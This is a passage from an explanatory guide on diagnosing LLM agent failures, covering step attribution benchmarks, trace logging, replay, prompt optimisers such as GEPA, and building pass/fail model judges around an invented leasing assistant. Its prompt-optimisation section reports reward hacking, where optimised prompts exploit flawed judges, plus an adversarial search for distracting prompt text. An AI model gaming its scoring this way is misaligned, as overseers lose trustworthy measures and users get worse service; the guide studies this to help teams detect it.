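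| Exact step found on Who&When | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three positional rules | 15.9% (first step) | 12.1% (last step) |
| Best result in the original 2025 study | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP, on half of the runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra with one prompt | 47.6% and 50.0% | Not tested |

The best original result on the hand-crafted runs is worse than always naming the last step. The 25.4% on the other runs comes from a version of the test that also gave the model the correct answer to the task. Always naming the second step would have done slightly better, at 26.0%. The newer methods score well above these rules on both sets. Naagarajan and Streif rechecked ten published results, and six clearly beat the best of the three simple rules.

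The audit's worst result was on TRAIL, the 2025 collection of expert-annotated traces on which Cemri and colleagues tested AdaMAST. Naagarajan and Streif asked GPT-4o to identify the decisive step in 143 of its traces, which average about 32 steps. GPT-4o never picked the exact step and came within two steps of it in only 18% of traces. Always picking the middle step was right in about 10% of research-task traces and 3% of software-task traces.

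This is weak evidence of what a current model could do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it was given only each step's name, status and attributes. The correct answer was also uncertain, since 81.1% of the traces contain more than one annotated error, with about four on average. A model could have been marked wrong for naming a real error other than the expected one.

### What the trace has to record

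A model can't find a mistake that the log leaves out. If the leasing assistant's log contained only the name and status of each tool call, a model reading it could see that the calendar search and the booking both succeeded, but not that the assistant had misread the date.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how much this matters. They generated 312 runs in which software agents had to update a particular record, such as a customer's order. In 216 of the runs, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, and a later step used it. Every tool then worked correctly on the wrong record, and only a final check revealed the problem. Zhu and Pu gave five models the same runs with different amounts of detail.

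With the full trace, the models found the step where the error began 33.8% to 97.2% of the time. With only metadata, or with a basic set of fields compatible with OpenTelemetry (a common standard for recording software activity), no model found it more than 0.5% of the time. From these reduced traces, the models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed.

The most important information was what each component had decided. When Zhu and Pu removed only this, every model's accuracy fell to zero. But they had designed the runs so that the error was in such a decision, and the size of the drop may differ for other kinds of failure. They also report that on TraceElephant, another 2026 benchmark with more natural runs, attribution improved by up to 76.5% when models saw complete traces, including the agents' inputs and context, instead of only the agents' outputs.

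The leasing assistant's log should therefore include the full prompt (including the current date), the model's output at each step, and the arguments and results of every tool call. A reader can then see from the arguments that the assistant searched the calendar for 5 June, and from the prompt whether the model was given the correct date.

Models sometimes name a cause when the evidence is missing. Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible traces, so the only correct response was to decline to name a cause. For three of the five models, a prompt to check the evidence first reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. The other two named a cause every time, even with that prompt.

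### Changing a step and running it again

FALAT and DeFA use a model to predict what would have happened if a step had been correct. A more direct test is to correct the step and rerun the rest. DoVer, a 2025 debugging system for multi-agent applications, does this, and REFLECT applies a patch for each suspected cause and replays the run.

For the leasing run, an engineer could change the date at step 2 to 19 June, let the assistant continue from there and check the calendar. This requires a test copy of the calendar and a person or model to play the renter, whose replies may differ from those in the original run.

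It also takes more than one attempt, because the assistant won't behave the same way each time. Suppose nine out of ten reruns with the corrected date end in the right booking. If four out of ten reruns also succeed when the engineer changes nothing and lets the model work out the date afresh, the correction has improved the success rate from 40% to 90%, not from zero. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

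Naagarajan and Streif used a kind of replay that needs no model calls. It works on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because τ-bench scores a run by the final state of its database. Their software first applies the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. It then checks after each step of the failed run whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions can no longer produce the target state.

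This test can identify a different step from the one a human would pick. In the leasing run, it would identify step 5, where the wrong booking enters the calendar, because misreading the date at step 2 changes nothing in the database. An engineer needs step 2 to prevent the mistake, but may care more about step 5 when adding a safeguard before the damage happens.

### Whether there is one decisive step

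Replay also showed that many failures have no decisive step of this kind. Among 596 failed τ-bench runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, only 66 (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early or passed the customer to a human, and the correct actions would still have worked at the end of the run.

The share of runs with a point of no return varies widely with the agent and the task. It was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench but 7.6% for a coding agent on software repairs. The coding figure also depends heavily on the definition of a recoverable run. It is 7.6% if the reference fix must still make the software pass its tests, but 52.4% if the criterion is instead that the fix applies to the changed code without conflict.

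When an agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the step where it gave up as the decisive one. That is usually the last step, so always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their sets of runs. Models tended to look for an earlier cause and got low scores. Telling one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, about the labelling rule raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, so much of its apparent failure came from using a different definition of the decisive step. A leasing team would have the same problem labelling a missed handoff, because the assistant could have handed off at any of several steps.

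Other failures need more than one correction. If the assistant misreads the date and also picks the wrong building, fixing only one mistake still leaves the renter with a bad booking, so neither is decisive under Who&When's definition. FALAT covers such failures by formally defining its target as the smallest set of steps that would save the run if all were corrected. However, Rafi and colleagues mostly consider single steps and warn that the method may be less precise when errors interact.

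People also find it hard to identify the step where a run went wrong. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs in Who&When, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and some disagreement remained when they first voted on each other's uncertain cases. They then discussed these cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were. Atla's annotators agreed well on where errors were, but deciding which of several errors made the run fail is harder.

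A newer version of the benchmark, Who&When Pro, partly avoids the problem by planting known errors in runs and accepting more than one answer for some of them. Scores on it are much higher. On 300 of its text runs, even the all-at-once prompt found an accepted step about 70% of the time with the three models Deng and colleagues tested, and DeFA reached up to 80.3%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so accuracy may be lower on a team's own traces.

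### A shortlist or a diagnosis

A developer rarely needs to be told the exact step where a run went wrong. A shortlist that usually includes it saves most of the work, because someone who knows the product can read a few suspect steps in a minute or two.

GPT-5.5 ranked the decisive step in its top three in 66.7% of the short Who&When runs. DeepSeek-R1, an older model which picked the exact step less often, did so in 75.4%. But three steps are about a third of such a run, and ranking steps by position alone put the decisive step in the top three 51.6% of the time. Reading the trace therefore added about 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 24 for DeepSeek-R1.

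A shortlist saves more reading on long runs but is also less reliable there. On the hand-crafted runs, which usually have about 50 steps, FALAT at best came within five steps of the decisive one 53.4% of the time. A developer who reads only the 11 steps centered on its prediction will find the cause in roughly half of the runs.

The more elaborate methods also have much less of an advantage when a nearby step is close enough. Across all 184 runs, DeFA came within three steps of the error 69.0% to 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% to 72.8% for the plain all-at-once prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the plain prompt was slightly better. A team that plans to read the surrounding steps can start with the plain prompt and build a dependency graph only if the results aren't good enough.

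A diagnosis has to identify what went wrong as well as where, and models are worse at identifying the error than at locating it. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the step in 76.3% to 80.3% of runs but named the right kind of error in only 34.0% to 41.0%. Atla's reviewers likewise accepted more of their judge's locations than its critiques. An engineer who is given the right step but the wrong explanation can still look in the wrong part of the system, for instance at the calendar tool when the model misread the date.

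Unreliable diagnoses can still help if something checks them or averages over many of them. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process.

For the leasing assistant, a sensible prompt would include the full numbered trace and ask for three suspect steps in order, with a quotation for each. It would also let the model reply that the trace doesn't show the cause. The engineer can read the earliest suspect first and treat the model's explanation as a guess to test with a rerun. Even if the model is right, the team still has to choose a fix. They could have ordinary code work out dates at step 2, or have the assistant state the full date at step 4 so that the renter can catch the mistake. The second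 fix would also let the renter catch wrong dates from other sources.

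## Proposing prompt revisions from observed failures

When a team knows that its assistant misreads dates, and roughly where in the run the mistake happens, the prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. A language model can draft an edit in seconds, and programs called *prompt optimisers* draft and test many edits without human involvement. Finding out whether an edit helps, and what else it changes, takes longer than writing it.

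### A suggested edit for date errors

In the simplest version, the model gets the current prompt, some failing traces and the notes a person wrote about them. If the failures involve dates, for example, a few traces in which the assistant handled dates correctly can show what the edit has to preserve. The model returns the exact wording of an edit, a reason for it, and the traces that support that reason. The request should also allow a response that no change to the prompt will help.

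Suppose that renters sent the leasing assistant these requests on Monday 1 June. (The examples are invented for illustration.)

| Request | Assistant booked | Correct date |
|---|---|---|
| "Two weeks from Friday" | Friday 5 June | Friday 19 June |
| "A week from Wednesday" | Wednesday 3 June | Wednesday 10 June |
| "Three weeks from Tuesday" | Tuesday 2 June | Tuesday 23 June |

The prompt gives today's date but doesn't explain how to work out other dates. The model might propose adding two sentences: "For requests like 'two weeks from Friday', find the coming Friday, then add 14 days. Before booking, state the full date and ask the renter to confirm it." The stated reason would be that in all three traces the assistant picked the nearest matching weekday and ignored the number of weeks.

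A person should check that reason before considering the wording. If the prompt had lacked today's date, the bookings could have looked just as wrong, but a rule about counting weeks would not have fixed them reliably. An engineer would have had to add code to put the date in the prompt.

Hamel's Blog gives a similar example involving an assistant that writes property summaries. Once a team has found 20 summaries that omit the pet policy, a model can read them and suggest specific changes to the prompt. Here too the edit depends on the cause, since a reminder to mention pets won't help if the search step never returned the policy.

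### Testing the edit on 60 cases

The team then runs the old and new prompts on 60 held-out date requests, which played no part in writing the edit. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

| | New prompt correct | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt correct | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Old prompt fails | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 51 | 9 | 60 |

Failures fall from 18 to 9. The new prompt fixes 12 cases and breaks 3 that used to work.

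An *exact sign test* shows how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 45 cases that came out the same both times and looks only at the 15 that changed. If the edit made no real difference, each of those would be as likely to break as to be fixed, like the toss of a coin. The numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 broken cases out of 15 are 1, 15, 105 and 455, so

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

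The leading factor of 2 accounts for results equally lopsided in the other direction. A p-value of 0.035 is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the edit helps.

Teams can't calculate this p-value from the totals alone. If the edit had fixed 15 cases and broken 6, failures would still have fallen from 18 to 9, but p would be about 0.078. Teams therefore need to save the result for each case under each prompt.

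The team should also read the three broken cases. Perhaps those renters had already given a full date, and the assistant asked them to confirm it again instead of booking. The team could then limit the confirmation rule to relative dates. But once it uses these cases to revise the edit, they are no longer held out, so it needs new ones to test the revision. Since the assistant's replies vary from run to run, rerunning the three cases with both prompts would also help show whether the edit caused the failures.

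### Textual gradients

Researchers soon automated this process. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presented ProTeGi, which borrows its vocabulary from neural network training. In training, a gradient shows how to adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors. ProTeGi uses "gradient" to mean a written criticism of the prompt.

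One step works like this:

1. Run the prompt on 64 labelled examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a model four errors at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, have a model rewrite the prompt to fix the problem, then paraphrase each rewrite twice.
4. Test a random selection of the new prompts on small samples, giving more tests to the promising ones, and carry the best four into the next step.

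*Beam search* keeps several prompts at each step instead of only the best one. Pryzant and colleagues ran six steps on each of four classification tasks, including spotting hate speech and detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. ProTeGi's prompts beat the starting prompts by 15.3% on average. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the reported score was the highest test score among the final candidates.

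Performance on the test examples peaked after about three steps. One of the rewritten prompts suited a single example but changed the task. The original prompt, for spotting attacks on a chatbot, missed a message asking for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on attacks, and the rewritten prompt asked instead whether a message was related to child grooming.

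The comparison with calculus is also loose, because a model's criticism isn't calculated the way a gradient is and may be wrong. A later paper is titled *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025).

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

Most 2026 comparisons use the optimiser GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025. ProTeGi based its criticisms only on wrong answers, but GEPA also uses the trace, including the model's reasoning and tool calls, and any written feedback from the scoring step. For the leasing assistant, that feedback might be "the calendar shows 5 June, but the renter asked for 19 June".

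GEPA needs two sets of examples, one to learn from and one to compare prompts on. It starts with a single prompt, scores it on the comparison set, and then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose** a prompt from those kept so far.
2. **Sample** three examples from the learning set and run the application on them, recording the traces, scores and feedback.
3. **Reflect.** A model reads the prompt along with those records and works out what went right or wrong.
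4. **Mutate.** The same model writes a new version of the prompt. If the application has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time, in turn.
5. **Test** the new version on the same three examples. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards it. If it does, GEPA keeps it and scores it on the whole comparison set.

When GEPA has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

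The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA chooses in step 1. Suppose it has three prompts for the leasing assistant. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

| Prompt | "Two weeks from Friday" | "The last Saturday in June" | "Move my tour back a day" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A: adds a rule for counting weeks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B: looks up the existing booking first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

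A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score would only revise A, and might never produce a prompt that looks up existing bookings. GEPA keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one example, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of these prompts to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples it scores best on. Here it would pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

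GEPA's rule seems to matter a lot. On four benchmarks, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search.

### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks: answering questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer), answering requests without leaking private information (PUPA), and solving two sets of mathematics problems. Using the small open model Qwen3 8B, they compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark.

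| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | GEPA | Runs GEPA used | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
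| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat reinforcement learning on every benchmark except AIME-2025, with up to 35 times fewer runs. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA used most of its runs to compare prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 of them. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that also chooses worked examples to put in the prompt. All the GEPA runs on that model cost $86.

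The starting prompts were very basic, though. On HotpotQA, the application searches twice, and the starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, such as to look for documents the first search had missed and not just rephrase the question. A competent engineer would probably have included some of that advice from the start. A team that has already worked on its prompt should expect to gain less than 31 points.

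### Independent comparisons

Later tests found smaller and less reliable gains. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) ran GEPA on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and tool use. With a single agent, GEPA raised scores by an average of 4.2 points. Scores rose 14 points on one set of coding problems, did not change on another, and fell 3.3 points on software repairs. That drop may be just one fewer successful repair, since the scores appear to be out of 30.

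The results varied more when several agents worked together and GEPA rewrote each agent's prompt in turn. They ranged from a gain of 24 points on a tool-use task to a loss of 16 on mathematics, where agents worked separately and then voted. On two of the tasks, the average effect fell from a 2.4-point gain with two agents to a 2.1-point loss with ten. Bai and Shi suggest that improvements to one agent get lost as more agents handle the work. A leasing assistant with one prompt avoids this problem, and tool use was among the tasks where optimisation helped most.

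Few studies compare GEPA with a person's attempt at the same prompt, but *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) does. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% (p = 0.005), while manual prompt engineering added 2.0 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). A direct comparison on a combined score favoured GEPA only narrowly (p = 0.047, with no correction for multiple tests), and the result comes from a single optimisation run. Part of the gain came from learning the format of the answer key, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. This helps users who need exact values, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

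An optimised prompt may also suit only the model it was made for. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found less transfer. GEPA's prompts did best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to create them, but hand-written prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both subjects tested and on GLM 5 in one. These tests seem to have had only 36 questions each, so some of the gaps may be noise. Still, a team that switches models should rerun its evals with both the optimised prompt and the old hand-written one.

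Running the search has become easier. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) has a coding agent carry out GEPA's loop from a plain-language description. Anthropic's hill-climb command also automates repeated revision and testing.

### Named categories or free-text reflection

In its reflection step, GEPA has a model describe each failure from scratch. A team that has already sorted its failures into categories could supply those categories instead. Cemri and colleagues tested this idea with AdaMAST, their method for building a failure taxonomy from an agent's own traces.

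Their best-known results come from checks during a run, not from prompt revisions. On 50 software repair tasks, a coding agent paused at set points, compared its recent steps with a list of failures, and tried to fix any it found.

| Guidance at each check | SWE-agent, one run per task | Claude Code, three runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | Not tested |
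| Fixed list of 14 failures | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST's list | 70% | 70.7% |

With SWE-agent, AdaMAST led free text by five tasks and the fixed list by one. This is some evidence that naming failures helps, but hardly any that a custom list beats a general one. With Claude Code, which had three times as many runs, AdaMAST led the fixed list by five runs out of 150.

A second experiment is closer to prompt revision. AdaEvolve, a search program, repeatedly rewrote an agent system's prompts and code, guided either by free-text reflection or by a diagnosis that used AdaMAST's categories. Using the categories led to scores 3.5 to 7.5 points higher than free-text reflection on all five benchmarks, though three of them had only 30 or 40 problems. The most convincing result is on 655 held-out olympiad problems, where the final system scored 91.9% with AdaMAST's categories, 89.5% with the fixed list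 and 87.9% with free text. However, each of these scores comes from a single search.

The names may not explain all of the improvement, because the AdaMAST diagnosis also included quotations from the traces and patterns that recurred across problems, which a free-text reflection might lack. A leasing team could still try adding "misreads a relative date", its definition and a count of recent cases to the feedback, since this takes little effort.

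### Fitting the prompt to the sample or the judge

An optimiser tries many prompts and keeps those that score well, so some of them will look good by luck. Suppose an edit makes the prompt no better overall but changes the result on 15 of the 60 date requests, fixing or breaking each at random. The chance that it fixes 12 or more is 1.8%. With ten such independent edits, the chance that at least one does so is about 16%. Teams should therefore use one set of cases to choose among edits and another, untouched set to test the winner.

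Testing on held-out conversations won't help if the scoring is wrong. Suppose a model judge passes any conversation in which the assistant offers to connect the renter with the office. An optimiser could get a perfect score, including on held-out conversations, by making the assistant add that offer to every reply. The office would then have to answer even routine questions, such as those about parking.

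In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied this problem with deliberately flawed scoring. In one task, a model had to build a chain of words in which neighbouring words belonged to a common phrase, then list possible objections to each link. The judge read these objections along with the chain, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. Across three tasks, GEPA generally raised the measured score while true quality fell.

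These runs exaggerate the risk, because Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits. They added the instruction partly because the models seemed to avoid suggesting any. But an optimiser can end up rewarding a prompt that benefits from a flaw even without looking for one.

The prompts usually described the exploit in plain language. When another model removed those passages, the measured score fell but true quality rose. That model knew which exploit to look for, and a person reading an unfamiliar prompt may not. Even so, reading the final prompt line by line and asking why each instruction would raise the score is a quick check. In the leasing example, a rule to mention the office in every reply would stand out.

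### Instructions that pile up

Prompts revised this way tend to grow, because each failure suggests another rule and nothing in the basic loop removes old ones. GEPA's standard reflection instructions add to the growth by telling the model to include all the niche facts about the task that it can find. *Beyond the Answer* found that the final prompt was often about twice as long as the first.

Some of those facts will go out of date. If a trace mentions that a one-bedroom costs $1,850, the reflecting model may copy that price into the prompt. The eval will still pass because its cases come from the same month, but the assistant will quote the wrong rent once the price changes. Prices should come from the search results, so a person reviewing the edit should remove them from the prompt.

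Irrelevant text can also make a prompt much worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt it found included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer. Ordinary clutter should do much less harm, since this search was for the worst case. But the drop would have been hard to predict from reading the prompt, which is a good reason to test every addition.

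Biddulph and Carroll used a model to divide finished prompts into segments and propose sets to remove, then kept the shorter versions that still scored well. They could often shorten a prompt substantially without lowering the score, and sometimes the score rose. A leasing team can do the same by hand, as long as its evals cover rare cases. If no test conversation includes a legal complaint, for example, the rule for handling one will look useless.

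### Faults outside the prompt

Some failures have causes outside the prompt. If the calendar tool returns times in the wrong time zone, a prompt optimiser may produce an instruction such as "subtract two hours from every slot", which works only until the clocks change or an engineer fixes the tool.

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of repairs on 443 failures from three platforms for building LLM applications. Its system, FlowFixer, writes checkable expectations for each step, such as that a travel plan must stay within budget. It uses violations of these expectations to find the step responsible for a failure and the likely cause, then edits the workflow. It can rewrite a prompt or add, remove or reorder steps. In one case, overlong questions crashed a question-answering assistant, and FlowFixer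 added a step to check the input first.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the failures and GEPA 58.8%. Only 47% of FlowFixer's repairs were to model or agent steps. The rest were to code and templates (20%), retrieval (15%), logic (11%) and tools (7%). GEPA may have done this well because a prompt can sometimes work around a fault elsewhere.

Diagnosis alone may not explain the gap between the two systems, because FlowFixer also kept a memory of earlier repairs and failed attempts. Without that memory, its success rate fell to 41.7%, well below GEPA's. A repair counted as successful if the workflow then passed on its original test inputs, so the result doesn't show how well either system's repairs work on new inputs. The distribution of repairs is still a useful warning to a team whose only tool is a prompt optimiser.

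### Husain and Shankar's case for writing prompts by hand

On Hamel's Blog, Husain and Shankar advise teams to be sceptical of prompt optimisers, especially early on. They argue that writing a prompt forces people to spell out their assumptions and decide what they want. A team that hands over this work too soon may never understand its own requirements. An optimiser also works towards a fixed measure, so it can reduce known failures but can't discover new ones. Criteria drift can also leave the measure out of date.

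They accept edits that a model suggests and a person reviews, and also optimisers for the final improvements to a prompt, once a team has a good set of evals.

The main argument for optimisers is that writing prompts by hand is tedious. Pryzant and colleagues describe it as onerous trial and error, and think people should write a quick first draft and let the program improve it. GEPA also answers part of Husain and Shankar's objection, because it can use people's written explanations of their scores as feedback, so notes from error analysis could guide the search directly. The result is readable text, so a team can learn from it. If an optimised prompt exploits a judge, the team can learn something about its own scoring that it may not have noticed.

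Neither side has tested whether people who write their own prompts understand their product better than people who read an optimiser's version. Husain and Shankar's point about new failures is harder to dispute, because someone would still have to tell GEPA that the complex offers no virtual tours.

Because optimisers need so much data, teams tend to end up following the order that Husain and Shankar recommend. Agrawal and colleagues used between 45 and 150 examples for learning on each benchmark, up to 300 more for comparing prompts, and a separate test set. A leasing team with 18 known date failures has far fewer. By the time it has a few hundred conversations with scores it trusts, people will have done much of the reading they might have skipped if they had started with an optimiser.

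## Turning a failure category into a model judge

A team that edits its prompt to reduce missed handoffs needs to check every new version for them. Reading hundreds of conversations after each change would take too long, so the check has to be automated. A few lines of code can detect some failures, but others need a model judge, which takes much more work to build.

### When code is enough

Code works whenever a rule can identify the failure, as in the calendar check for double bookings, and it requires no labeled examples. For missed handoffs, code can check the log for a transfer, but it can't determine whether the assistant should have transferred the renter. A search for "human" or "manager" would miss "is anyone actually reading these?" and flag "the manager at my last place was awful". Code can still set aside the conversations that ended in a transfer, so that the judge reads only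 the rest.

According to Hamel's Blog, a judge takes at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so it makes sense only for failures that remain after the obvious fixes. Often the team never wrote what it wanted in the application's prompt. If the leasing prompt lacks instructions on when to involve a person, the team should add them first and see how many missed handoffs remain. In the flow chart in Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, teams also fix the errors they find before they build a judge.

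### A judge for missed handoffs

According to Hamel's Blog, the most common mistake is using one judge to catch too many kinds of error. The question "Was this a good conversation?" covers tone, accuracy, dates and handoffs, so nobody can tell from a "no" what to fix. The leasing judge should check only whether the assistant missed a handoff.

The short definition in the taxonomy is a starting point, but the judge needs more detail. A judge prompt from Lenny's Podcast lists five situations that call for a person: an explicit request, a topic that company policy reserves for staff, a sensitive complaint, missing or failed tool data, and a same-day tour. A fuller version might read as follows. (The wording is invented for illustration.)

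> Decide whether the assistant missed a handoff in this conversation.
>
> FAIL if the conversation ended without a transfer and any of these is true: the renter asked for a person; the renter mentioned legal action, discrimination or an injury; a tool failed and the assistant could not help without it; the renter wanted a tour today.
>
> PASS otherwise. A question about office hours is not a request for a person.
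>
> Quote the message that determined your decision, briefly explain your reasoning, then write PASS or FAIL.

The examples come from a domain expert, who gives each conversation a verdict and a written critique. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, suggest writing critiques that a brand-new employee could understand. Passes get critiques too. (These examples are invented for illustration.)

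| Conversation | Label | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Renter disputes a deposit and says a lawyer will call; assistant quotes the deposit policy | Fail | The policy was right, but any mention of a lawyer needs a person |
| Renter asks when the office opens; assistant gives the hours | Pass | The renter wanted information and got it |
| Renter asks for a person, then writes "never mind, found it" | Pass | The renter no longer needed anyone |

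Hamel's Blog recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode, in three sets. With 200, the split might be:

- **30 for examples.** The team picks a few clear cases from these to put in the judge's prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) likewise chose examples whose scores human raters agreed on.
- **85 for tuning.** The team runs the judge on these, reads its mistakes and revises the prompt.
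- **85 for the final test.** Nobody looks at the judge's results on these until the prompt is finished.

The tuning and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 failures. If 3.1% of conversations contain a missed handoff, as in the earlier invented example, a random sample would need about 2,600 conversations to yield 80 failures across both sets. Conversations with complaints had a rate of 40%, so about 200 of those would be enough. But a judge tested only on those might do worse on missed handoffs that nobody complained about, so some of the failures should come from other searches.

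The judge needs only part of the trace. For handoffs, it needs the messages, any tool errors and the transfer record, but probably not the floor plans that the search returned. Hamel's Blog suggests removing one piece of context at a time to see whether the judge's agreement with the expert changes. It also recommends starting with a powerful model and trying cheaper ones later. The judge can usually use the same model as the assistant, since it does a different task.

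The team then measures the judge's true positive and true negative rates. Husain and Shankar's 2025 guide counts a pass as the positive class, so its true positive rate is the true negative rate on Hamel's Blog, and vice versa.

### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5

Hamel's Blog argues against having the judge give a score from 1 to 5, which many teams prefer because it captures partial success. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. A rise in the average from 3.2 to 3.7 also doesn't show what improved for users. To track partial progress, a team can instead use several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in a reply.

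Hamel's Blog also says that scales need larger samples to detect a change, but that is true only if graders use the scale inconsistently. When they use it consistently, five levels carry more information than two, so a smaller sample may be enough.

The evidence for binary labels is mixed. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which graded long research reports, agreement between judges and people (macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that gain is automatic, because merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), judges agreed with one another almost as often with three verdicts (92.3%) as with two (94.1%). Its third verdict separated requirements that a response contradicted from those it failed to meet, which is a clearer distinction than "partly good". So the vagueness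 of a middle option may do more harm than the number of options.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups' average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. People and models can therefore use a scale in similar ways. But the study didn't test pass-or-fail labels, and averaging six models hides individual errors. Agreement on the 0-to-5 scale was also much higher for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (0.905) than for open-ended conversations (0.517), which are more like leasing conversations.

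Scales are more useful than pass-or-fail verdicts for choosing among several good answers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best response to each prompt as training data. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the top score was tied for 77–78% of prompts, so most choices were random picks among tied responses. Even so, they detected no difference in quality between models trained on data selected with the different formats.

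A middle verdict can also show that a judge is unsure. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) argues that converting verdicts of 0.5 to pass or fail loses this information, because the conversion completely reordered its ranking of judges. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, so the judges that gave 0.5 most often were bound to rise. For the leasing assistant, a reasonable compromise is to let the judge answer "unsure" and send those conversations to the expert. The team has little use for a finer scale because it is counting missed handoffs, not ranking conversations.

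### How EvalGen chooses checks

Writing a judge by hand means guessing which wording will match the expert's judgement. EvalGen, a tool that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built and tested, has a model write several versions and uses a person's grades to choose between them:

1. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a length limit or a tone. The user edits, deletes or adds to them, and decides whether code or a model should check each one.
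2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the application's outputs.
3. While this happens, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, and shows the user how well it matches.

EvalGen scores a check by its *coverage*, the share of bad outputs that it fails, and its *false failure rate*, the share of good outputs that it fails:

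alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Coverage is the same as the true positive rate, and 1 minus the false failure rate is the true negative rate. Suppose a user has graded 20 leasing conversations, 8 bad and 12 good, and EvalGen has three candidates for missed handoffs. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

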